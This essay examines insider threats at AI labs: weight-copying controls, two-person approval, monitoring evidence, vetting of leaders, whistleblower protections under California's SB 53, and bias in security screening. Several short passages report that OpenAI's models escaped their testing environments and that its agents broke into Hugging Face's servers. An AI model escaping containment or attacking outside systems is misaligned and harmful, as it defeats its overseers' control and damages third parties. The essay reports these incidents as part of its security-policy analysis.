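Logging may not prevent a theft, but it can help a lab stop one early or identify the thief. From the second security level up, RAND recommends recording every sensitive action in a log that staff can add to but not edit. From the third, it also recommends that people review samples of the activity and that software flag unusual patterns. A lab can also leave a fake copy of the weights on a server that nobody has reason to open and investigate anyone who does, though many of the experts thought such traps ineffective. A permanent record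 should deter a thief who hopes to keep working in the industry more than one who plans to leave the country.

Prompt removal of access matters most with people who are changing jobs. RAND recommends that permissions expire unless renewed, so that departing employees lose access even if the lab forgets to revoke it. When someone resigns, a lab should remove their ability to copy weights then, not on their last day, and check their recent downloads. Employees can also become a risk without resigning, so Thiergart and colleagues would let a lab suspend access as soon as warning signs appear.

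### Twenty people who can copy the weights

Suppose each of the 20 people with copying rights has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. That is an invented figure, ten times the base rate used for a whole lab earlier, on the assumption that spies would concentrate on these people. If n people each have a chance p of being harmful, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

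The chance that all 20 are harmless is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82 per cent, which leaves an 18 per cent chance that at least one is harmful. If copying takes two people, a thief needs an accomplice, so the lab must also subtract the chance that exactly one person is harmful:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

| Arrangement | Chance that the group contains enough harmful people to copy the weights |
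|---|---|
| 20 people, each able to copy alone | 18% |
| The same, after screening halves each person's risk | 10% |
| 5 people, each able to copy alone | 5% |
| 20 people, two needed | 2% |
| 5 people, two needed | 0.1% |

Screening would do very well to halve each person's risk. The honesty test discussed earlier, which had a validity of 0.3, rejected a fifth of applicants but reduced the share of badly behaved people among the rest only from 10 to 7.9 per cent. By contrast, a lab needs only an afternoon to remove 15 people's permission to copy the weights, provided it finds another way for them to do their work.

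The 2 per cent could be too high, because two harmful people may not know about each other or want the same thing. It could also be too low, because an honest colleague may approve a request without checking it. Ding's colleague did something similar by scanning Ding's badge for him. If a lone thief gets one attempt and has a one in ten chance of finding such a colleague, the risk rises from 1.7 to 3.3 per cent.

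### When a recruiter needs two people

These calculations assume independence, meaning that a harmful person's colleagues are no more likely than anyone else to be harmful. A foreign intelligence service can easily break that assumption, because if it needs two people to copy the weights, it will try to recruit two.

RAND describes several ways to get help from an insider, including bribery, extortion and training candidates before they apply. Recruiters can hide whom they work for. They can tell one engineer that they represent campaigners for more openness and tell another that they want to slow AI down, so both may help the same government without knowing it. Recruiters can also persuade someone to copy a minor file, then threaten to report them unless they copy more.

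Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a foreign service targets the team. If it does, each of the 20 people has a 10 per cent chance of working for it; otherwise nobody is harmful. Each person's overall risk is still 1 per cent. Compared with the case where each person's risk is independent, the chance of at least one harmful person falls from 18 to 9 per cent, because harmful people tend to come in groups, but the chance of two or more rises from 2 to 6 per cent. Two-person integrity therefore removes only about a third of the risk, rather than nine-tenths.

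Reducing the number of people still helps. With five instead of 20, the chance that two or more are harmful is 0.8 per cent in this example.

The draft standard also quotes government advice to rotate the people who give joint approval. If two of the 20 are colluding and the lab picks a pair at random for each copy, the chance of picking those two is 1 in 190. But if the lab makes a copy every week, the chance that they are paired at least once in a year is 24 per cent. Rotation therefore protects rare actions much better than routine ones. At the fourth level, RAND would not let even a pair enter the room with the weights without somebody else's approval.

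### Does monitoring staff work?

Monitoring can reduce ordinary theft. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions by staff. Recorded theft fell by about a fifth and sales rose, seemingly mainly because staff changed their behaviour rather than because dishonest workers left. Researchers could measure the change because waiters steal small sums often, but theft of weights by engineers is too rare to measure in the same way.

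Broader monitoring has a worse record. In 2022 Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar pooled 70 samples from research on electronic monitoring at work. Monitored workers were slightly less satisfied with their jobs (a correlation of −0.10), slightly more stressed (0.11) and slightly more prone to counterproductive work behaviour (0.09), and they performed no better. Employers may monitor people more closely where misconduct is already a problem, so this doesn't prove that monitoring causes misconduct. The results still suggest that a lab shouldn't expect general surveillance to reduce it.

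RAND cites a US Defense Department report on people convicted of taking material from their employers. In almost 40 per cent of the cases, someone had noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest. That supports making it easy for staff to report concerns, but in most of the cases colleagues apparently had nothing to report.

The evidence favours recording what people do with the weights over recording everything they do. A log of copying requests is short enough for somebody to read, and it doesn't require the lab to collect staff's private messages or count their keystrokes. Narrow logging would miss warning signs in someone's wider behaviour, but security staff who receive thousands of alerts a day could easily miss them too.

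### Open code and closed rooms at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff have reportedly had wide access to one another's work. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, cites five people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, where anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own job. Much of its research documentation was on GitHub and Slack.

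The store's size and disorder may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. A court filing also says that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If so, he did some of his research with a tool the company gave its staff for ordinary work. A lab that separates its projects should make sure its internal assistants can retrieve only what the person asking is allowed to see.

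OpenAI told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store doesn't contain model weights. If that is right, an engineer browsing the shared code couldn't have copied a model, but might still have learned a good deal about how to build one.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that three of Reuters' sources also said researchers could change internal testing tools without a regular security review. OpenAI says it now reviews them periodically. Nobody has shown that any of these practices led to a leak or to the recorder incident. But after Alfozan's arrest, researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on what staff can access.

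Constantin reports that both OpenAI and Meta also keep some staff out of parts of their offices. OpenAI reportedly also keeps some technology on offline computers and blocks outside connections unless someone approves them. These measures make casual snooping harder. The reports don't include how many people at either company can copy the weights, or whether copying takes two of them. These two facts matter most in the calculation above.

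### Will labs in a race pay for it?

The stricter safeguards would change how researchers work. Many existing tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights, so they don't meet even the third level. At the fourth level, a change to the code that controls access would have to wait at least a day so that several people could object. Thiergart and colleagues would ban researchers from writing and running code interactively on the systems that hold the weights. They concede that their limits on outgoing data might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

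Researchers who resent this can move to a lab with looser rules and take what they know with them. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of that harm varied widely.

Some critics think competition will stop labs from slowing down for security. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", as AsiaOne reports. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI laid off members of the team that protected its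 weights and software from theft, and said it was adapting to a wider set of threats, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*.

But labs sometimes choose security over speed. In August 2026 OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, which must have delayed other projects. It did so after its models had escaped, so the move may show only that labs will accept such delays after an embarrassing failure.

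The argument that security makes a lab fall behind in a race is strongest against expensive measures, such as isolated data centres. It is weaker against two-person approval for copying weights, because a lab seldom needs to make a full copy and the second person might spend ten minutes on each one. A lab in a race also has a selfish reason to prevent theft, since a rival with its weights would catch up at once. But stolen weights could also harm everybody else, and self-interest doesn't account for that harm, so a lab left to itself will probably spend too little on security. A common minimum standard would help, because careful labs would no longer fall behind careless ones.

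To reduce the immediate cost, Thiergart and colleagues propose that labs start now on the things that take years, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips, so that they could switch to the fifth level within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft, though that doesn't commit either company to following it.

### What screening still adds

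Once copying takes two people, screening prevents fewer thefts but reduces the danger by a larger proportion. Without the two-person rule, halving each person's risk lowers the danger from 18 to 10 per cent. With the rule, it lowers the danger from 1.7 to 0.4 per cent, a cut of almost three-quarters, because both members of a harmful pair have to pass the screening. This again assumes independence, and screening would help less against a service that had trained all its candidates to pass.

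Limiting access also makes careful screening affordable. At the government's price for a Top Secret investigation, a lab would pay about $110,000 to investigate 20 people, or 0.4 per cent of the cost for a staff of 5,000. A test with 90 per cent specificity would wrongly flag about two of the 20, compared with about 500 of the 5,000, and the lab could investigate both cases properly.

The lab should apply the same scrutiny to people who could switch the safeguards off. An administrator who can change the data limit, grant new permissions or turn off logging may be more dangerous than a researcher with copying rights. The lab can require two people for those actions as well, but whoever maintains the system that enforces this rule might be able to bypass it.

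## How can safety decisions be protected without removing dissenters?

Copying a model's weights is a definite act that a computer can block, so a lab can require two people to approve it. A bad judgment about safety is much harder to block. A *safety decision* is a choice about which tests to run on a model, what to report about the results, or whether to release the model, hold it back or halt its training. An insider who has a say in such a decision may be able to corrupt it without any special access.

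### How an insider could corrupt a decision

A tester can mislead colleagues with accurate numbers or, more crudely, invent a result. Suppose a lab won't release a model that solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks. Scores vary from run to run, and this model has a 30 per cent chance of scoring below that limit on any run. A tester who runs it five times and reports only the lowest score has an 83 per cent chance of reporting a score that allows release. They could also give the model fewer attempts at each task and say they were saving time.

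A manager could leave a colleague's warning out of the summary that reaches the chief executive. A member of the release committee could secretly own shares in a customer that is waiting for the model. Conversely, someone with a stake in a competitor could argue for delaying a safe model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* adds that an insider could undermine safety research or tamper with the training of later models, and that the damage could build up unnoticed.

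Screening for staff who might corrupt safety decisions is harder than screening for theft, because a weakened safety test can look like an honest difference of opinion and an investigator has to work out what someone intended. Nobody knows how many safety decisions insiders have corrupted, so a lab also can't check whether any interview or questionnaire predicts who will do it.

Senior leaders also make the most important decisions. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Two months earlier a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.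 No court has ruled on these claims, but if they are true, better vetting of junior staff would not have prevented the conduct they describe.

### Who vets the leaders?

Accounting fraud is a useful comparison because it also consists of misleading reports. In *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2010), Mark Beasley, Joseph Carcello and colleagues examined 347 cases in which American regulators accused a listed company of falsifying its accounts. The regulators named the chief executive, the finance chief or both in 89 per cent of these cases. Regulators may prefer to pursue senior people, but the figure is too high for junior employees acting alone to have committed most of the fraud.

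Powerful people are often exempt from the vetting that their staff go through. American presidents and members of Congress can see classified information without a security clearance. Similarly, nobody interviews a company's founder for the job.

Some industries vet their leaders. An American company that wants classified government contracts must get security clearances for its most senior manager and the chair of its board. Its other directors must either get clearances too or formally give up access to classified information. British regulators must approve senior bank managers before they start the job. The bank also collects references covering the past six years and reassesses each manager's fitness every year.

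There is a little evidence that such checks can help identify risk. In *Executives' "Off-the-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (2015), Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith found that American executives with a record of breaking the law outside work were more likely to commit accounting fraud, while those who owned expensive houses, cars and boats were not. Most executives with a record never commit fraud, so a record justifies looking more closely at someone but not rejecting them.

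The big American labs don't appear to have published how they vet their own directors and chief executives. Companies publicly traded in the United States, which now include Anthropic, must disclose certain legal troubles of their leaders and most deals over $120,000 between those leaders and the company. These disclosures would expose some conflicts of interest, but not a habit of ignoring safety warnings.

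A board with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last, whether or not its distrust is justified. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that Sam Altman didn't tell the board he owned the company's start-up fund. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. In November 2023 the board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Fortune (2024) reported that three directors who focused on the safety of very advanced AI then lost their seats.

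### Testing for loyalty

Employing only people who are loyal to the lab may not prevent corrupted safety decisions. An employee who is loyal to the leaders may help them bury a bad test result, and a colleague who objects will look disloyal.

In July 2026 more than a thousand staff at the top AI companies called for ways to slow down the most advanced AI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, put the number from OpenAI at 394. Suppose OpenAI had five harmful insiders and, improbably, all five had signed. A security team that investigated every OpenAI signatory would be investigating 389 harmless people, and everyone else would learn to keep their worries to themselves.

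Strong convictions sometimes lead to betrayal, as they did with Klaus Fuchs. Employers should act on conduct, such as copying files without permission, rather than on opinions. But an employer that wants to remove people for their opinions can find misconduct in almost anyone's past.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the bomb anyway. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Much of his letter relied on facts the commission already had when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, was a personal enemy of Oppenheimer's and had supported the hydrogen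 bomb.

The review of Oppenheimer that followed had most of the features of structured vetting. He received written charges, and a panel of three heard sworn witnesses for almost four weeks in April and May 1954. Most of the charges concerned communist friends and relatives, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

The panel spent a week reading FBI files with the commission's lawyer before the hearing opened. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearance and couldn't see many of the documents. The FBI also listened to his conversations with them and passed information to Strauss.

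The security concerns about Oppenheimer had a real basis. In 1943 he lied to security officers about a friend who had sounded him out on behalf of a Soviet contact, and he admitted at the hearing that he had told them a "cock-and-bull story". Lying to investigators would still count heavily against anyone applying for a clearance.

The panel found that Oppenheimer was loyal and good at keeping secrets, yet voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result by four to one, when his consulting contract had one day left. It dropped the hydrogen bomb as a reason and cited his character and associations instead.

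In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the decision. Her department had taken over the commission's nuclear work. She said the commission had broken its own rules, and that its leaders seemed to have cared more about discrediting Oppenheimer in the debate over nuclear weapons than about protecting secrets.

The formal procedure failed because one side controlled it. Strauss chose the panel, his agency decided what the defence could read, and he voted on the final result. But the written record later made it possible to show what had gone wrong, which would have been much harder if Strauss had simply stopped asking for Oppenheimer's advice.

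### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

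OpenAI said in a statement that its investigation had confirmed that the three dismissed researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The *Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

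The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and he and his colleagues say the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and checked with his managers.

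Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, she had received access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and later clicked on a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information to *The Information*, a technology news site that had published details of an OpenAI model.

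OpenAI has a reasonable argument that safety staff must follow the same rules on secrets as everybody else. Details of how its newest model works would be valuable to a competitor, and the company can hardly publish those secrets to prove its case. A wish to slow AI down also doesn't explain by itself why these three lost their jobs, because hundreds of their colleagues had signed the same petition. But at least two of the three say the reasons they heard concerned contacts their jobs required, and OpenAI has given no public details to contradict them. The two accounts could both be partly right, since a researcher can break an information rule in good faith while trying to help an investigator.

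Outsiders still don't know what information was involved, which rules applied, or whether other people did the same and kept their jobs. NPR reports that METR declined to comment. Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour about a memo to the board, which they say nobody raised with them. Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because IT records would show when she asked for her access to be removed and email records would show how soon she reported the mistake. If her access had expired automatically, the problem might not have arisen.

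OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher there, said the company told him that his memo to the board about poor security was a major reason for firing him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to his dismissal. The immediate trigger was a document he had shared with outside researchers. He thought he had removed everything sensitive, but the company objected to a line about planning for very advanced AI by 2027 or 2028.

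Two disputes are too few to establish that OpenAI punishes dissent, but in both, the two sides disagreed about where normal consultation ended and leaking began. A written list of what staff may share with an evaluator, and who can approve exceptions, would protect careful researchers and make real breaches easier to prove. Korbak and colleagues ask for clear rules of this kind. An independent reviewer with access to the evidence could also tell staff whether the evidence justified the dismissals, without revealing any secrets in it.

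### Which remedies work against a bad leader?

Most safeguards work better against subordinates, because a leader can often overrule the people who operate them.

| Remedy | Against a bad subordinate | Against a bad leader |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sign-off | Yes, if the reviewer can rerun tests | Only if the leader can't choose or dismiss the reviewer |
| Separated duties | Yes | Weak, if everyone reports to the same leader |
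| Written criteria and reasons | Yes | Partly, because overruling them leaves a record |
| Disclosure of financial interests | Partly, if people answer honestly | Partly, if the board can exclude the leader from a decision |
| Protected reporting | Yes | Yes, if reports can bypass the leader |

The best evidence on independent sign-off comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment on 473 of these factories. The researchers picked some factories at random, assigned their auditors by lottery, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely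 to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

Letting an AI lab pick its own evaluator and decide what the evaluator may see is closer to the old system in Gujarat. According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access like employees have. That access would help them find hidden results, but they would be more independent if OpenAI couldn't withdraw it after an unwelcome report.

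Separating duties means, for example, that one team trains a model and another grades its safety tests. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after letting Nick Leeson run both its trading in Singapore and the office that recorded his trades, which allowed him to hide more than £800 million in losses. But a chief executive who wants a model released can pressure both teams.

Written criteria are most useful when a lab sets them before it sees the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large American heart-disease trials in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 trials found one. Other things also changed, so registration may not explain the whole drop. A lab could likewise choose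 the tests, the number of runs and the release threshold in advance. The tester in the earlier example would then have to report all five scores.

Objections need to be in writing too, and to reach the person who decides. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the official inquiry found that NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the objection. If a lab's rules required any written dissent to accompany the recommendation, a manager would have to break a rule to hide it. The person deciding could still ignore the dissent but couldn't later deny having seen it.

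Disclosing a financial interest can backfire if it is the only safeguard. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who earned more if the estimate was high. The advisers' average suggestion rose from about $20 when they kept this secret to about $24 when they disclosed it, perhaps because they felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. A lab should therefore remove people with a serious conflict from the decision. It can't remove everyone who owns ordinary company shares, because most of its staff do, which is another reason to use an outside reviewer.

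### Protected reporting and SB 53

Employees often notice wrongdoing that official watchdogs miss. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees brought 17 per cent of the externally detected cases to light, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the main financial regulator. Of the employees whom the researchers could name, 82 per cent were dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed as a result. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere.

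California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI passed in 2025, offers protection but no such reward. It applies to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and it is stricter for those with annual revenue above $500 million (METR, 2026). Labs may not punish a covered employee for reporting a serious danger or a breach of SB 53 to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025). Once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

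SB 53 also requires larger labs to run an anonymous reporting channel and to give anyone who files a report monthly updates. Officers and directors must see the reports at least quarterly, but, as Tech Policy Press points out, a lab doesn't have to show a report to an officer or director accused in it. This exception makes SB 53 one of the few remedies designed to account for bad leaders.

SB 53's whistleblower protections have large gaps. A reported danger must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, under the definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025). A researcher who suspects that a colleague softened one test may struggle to show a danger that large. They would have a stronger case if the lab had broken its own published safety framework, since the law requires labs to follow it. Late amendments removed contractors from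 the protections and cut the law's highest fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the protections cover only people employed under California law. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

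This part of SB 53 doesn't protect reports to private evaluators such as METR. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for what he told METR, it probably wouldn't help him unless he had also raised a serious danger with his managers or the authorities and was dismissed for that. Protecting reports to approved evaluators would close the gap, provided the law also required the evaluators to protect trade secrets.

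A protected report is useful only if someone can judge whether it is true. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* notes that the attorney general's office must be able to verify a claim that a model could help build a bioweapon, and that the office planned to hire an AI expert. One expert may be enough to identify the urgent reports, but probably not to rerun a lab's tests.

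## Who is wrongly turned away, and what does the law allow?

Harmful insiders are so rare that almost everyone a lab's screening flags will be harmless. These mistakes can affect some groups more than others. An interviewer may favor people who resemble them, but a written rule based on the wrong criterion can do more damage because it applies to everyone.

### Group differences in interviews and tests

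*Adverse impact* is a markedly lower pass rate for one protected group than for another. American employers usually check for it with the four-fifths test, which comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. If 50 per cent of one group pass an interview and 30 per cent of another do, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.6. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. It doesn't prove discrimination, but under the guidelines the employer then has to show that the interview measures something the job requires.

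Sackett and colleagues list the average score gap between White and Black Americans on common hiring methods, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). The table converts these gaps into four-fifths ratios, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Method | Gap | Ratio if half of White applicants pass | Ratio if a fifth of White applicants pass |
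|---|---|---|---|
| Ability test | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Structured interview | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Integrity test | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Structured interviews have a slightly smaller gap than unstructured ones and also predict job performance better. Integrity tests have the smallest gap of the four. The ability test has by far the largest, but a lab has no reason to count ability when deciding whom to trust with model weights. Even for predicting job performance, Sackett and colleagues calculate that dropping the ability test from their six-part combination lowers its validity only from 0.61 to 0.56.

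The four-fifths test works badly for security screening because it compares pass rates, and nearly everyone passes. Suppose an unstructured interview passes 90 per cent of White applicants. With a gap of 0.32 standard deviations between the groups' average scores, it would pass about 83 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, yet the interview rejects 17 per cent of Black applicants and 10 per cent of White applicants. A lab could reject a fifth of one group and nobody from another and still meet the threshold. Labs should therefore compare rejection rates as well.

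The test is also unreliable for small groups. If a lab screens ten people from each of two groups, and everyone has the same 40 per cent chance of passing, the ratio of the two pass rates will fall below 0.8 about two-thirds of the time by chance. So the test can't show whether a lab chose its 20 weight custodians fairly.

Many researchers at AI labs come from abroad, so bias against foreigners may matter more there than the gap in the table. The economist Philip Oreopoulos sent thousands of invented CVs to employers in Toronto for *Why Do Skilled Immigrants Struggle in the Labor Market?* (2009). Employers offered interviews to 16 per cent of applicants with English-sounding names and 11 per cent of those with Chinese, Indian or Pakistani names. They judged the CVs by impression, as a hiring manager at a lab might.

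### What clearance records show

US Navy records suggest that structured vetting can treat groups equally. *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities* (Lo, Ciani and colleagues, 2023) covers 976,858 sailors, Marines, civilians and contractors between 2017 and 2019. Among those whose clearance was under review, 1.3 per cent of Black and Asian staff received a formal notice that the government intended to refuse or revoke it, compared with 1.4 per cent of White and Hispanic staff. About 0.5 per cent of each group lost or failed to get a clearance. Among service members, being born abroad or in a Muslim-majority country made no clear difference.

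Lo and colleagues think standard procedures may explain this. The files don't state a person's race, and investigators meet the person only for an interview. Promotion in the Navy depends more on personal judgment. In a study they cite, women and ethnic minorities were promoted less often, largely because they received lower subjective evaluations.

The results are suspiciously even, though. Age hardly mattered either, and contractors, reservists and full-time sailors had nearly the same rate of security incidents despite their different work. Black and Hispanic sailors and Marines were also more likely than White ones to face a recorded investigation or court martial between 2013 and 2017, which should have affected some clearances. A mistake in linking personnel records to security records would make real differences look smaller. This is only a suspicion, but another team should repeat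 the analysis before anyone relies on the results.

The study also leaves out people who never applied because they expected a refusal. It didn't measure delays either, though someone can lose a job because of a two-year wait even if they are eventually approved.

Elsewhere in government, there is very little data. RAND's *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* set out to compare outcomes by race but could not, because the process doesn't collect applicants' race. RAND's *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* found the same gap for gender and sexual orientation. Intelligence officials have considered looking for racial differences themselves. Federal News Network's *Is the security clearance process biased?* reports that they saw foreign contacts, such as relationships with people in China, as one possible cause.

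### When the written rule is the problem

In the late 1940s American officials decided that gay employees were a security risk because foreign agents could blackmail them. The State Department dismissed 91 people for homosexuality between 1947 and 1949, according to a history published by the NSA. When the CIA introduced routine polygraphs in 1948, it asked about homosexual activity, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. In April 1953 President Eisenhower signed an order that made "sexual perversion" a ground for refusing a clearance.

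Federal Times (2023) reports that more than 5,000 people lost or were refused government work during this period, some only because of suspicions about their sexuality or politics. David Johnson, a professor who has studied the purge, told the newspaper that nobody had ever produced an example of an American who betrayed secrets under this kind of blackmail.

The policy also made blackmail easier, since employees had more to fear from a blackmailer if exposure would end their careers. Standard questions and a clear rule didn't help, because the rule was based on an untested theory. The 1995 presidential order on clearances finally stated that sexual orientation alone should not count against anyone.

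### Nationality as a proxy for risk

A lab that worries about a particular foreign government might refuse to employ that country's citizens. If one in 1,000 of those citizens is harmful, the ban excludes 999 harmless people for each harmful one.

The ban would still remove mostly harmless people if the real risk were higher, as its supporters could argue. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, 1,000 of them from the country in question, and four of its five harmful insiders are among those 1,000. Staff from that country are then 16 times as likely to be harmful as their colleagues from elsewhere, but the ban would remove 996 harmless people along with the four harmful ones. As a test, nationality would have a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of about 80 per cent, which is worse than the imaginary test that flagged 500 innocent people at a lab of this size.

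The case for considering nationality is that a government can put more pressure on its own citizens than on other people, not that those citizens are disloyal. A government can refuse to renew a passport, question someone on a visit home or threaten their parents. Since 2017 Chinese law has required citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An engineer who has never wanted to harm anyone may still give in when a brother's job or freedom is at stake. A lab that ignored this danger completely would be careless.

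Nationality is a crude measure of how exposed someone is to pressure from a foreign government. A naturalised American may have parents in Shanghai or Riyadh, while a Chinese citizen may have no close family left in China. Governments also recruit citizens of other countries. In 2014 and 2015, Saudi Arabia obtained private data about its critics from two Twitter employees. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, looked at thousands of accounts and then fled to Saudi Arabia. A ban on hiring Saudis would have kept him out, but not Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen whom a jury convicted in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent.

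Just Security recommends judging contacts and conduct instead. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the 1,000 foreign staff have undeclared outside work or regular dealings with their government's officials, and that these 50 include two of the four harmful insiders. Investigating them would affect 48 harmless people, while a ban on foreign staff would affect 996. However, the investigation would miss two harmful insiders whom the ban would remove.

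Screening for foreign contacts can amount to screening for nationality. The "substantive contacts" in the American arms-export rules include continuing contact with a country's nationals as well as its agents, so a weekly call to one's mother could count, and almost every immigrant would have something to declare. A lab could avoid much of this by giving little weight to ordinary family contact and much more to concealed payments, jobs or dealings with officials. If a relative is vulnerable, the lab can offer help and make sure that the employee can't copy model weights alone.

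### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage. The argument for it was serious. About 80 per cent of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, according to its *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2021). In 2021 the FBI's director told Congress that the bureau had about 2,000 open cases linked to the Chinese government.

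By September 2021, the initiative had led to 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions, according to the Los Angeles Times (2021). Many cases concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than stolen secrets. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, of concealing such ties in grant applications, but dropped every charge in January 2022.

*MIT Technology Review* counted at least 150 defendants in 77 cases across the whole programme, according to AAJA Voices. About three-quarters of the cases had not led to a conviction by December 2021. Some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad, so this doesn't mean three-quarters of the defendants were innocent.

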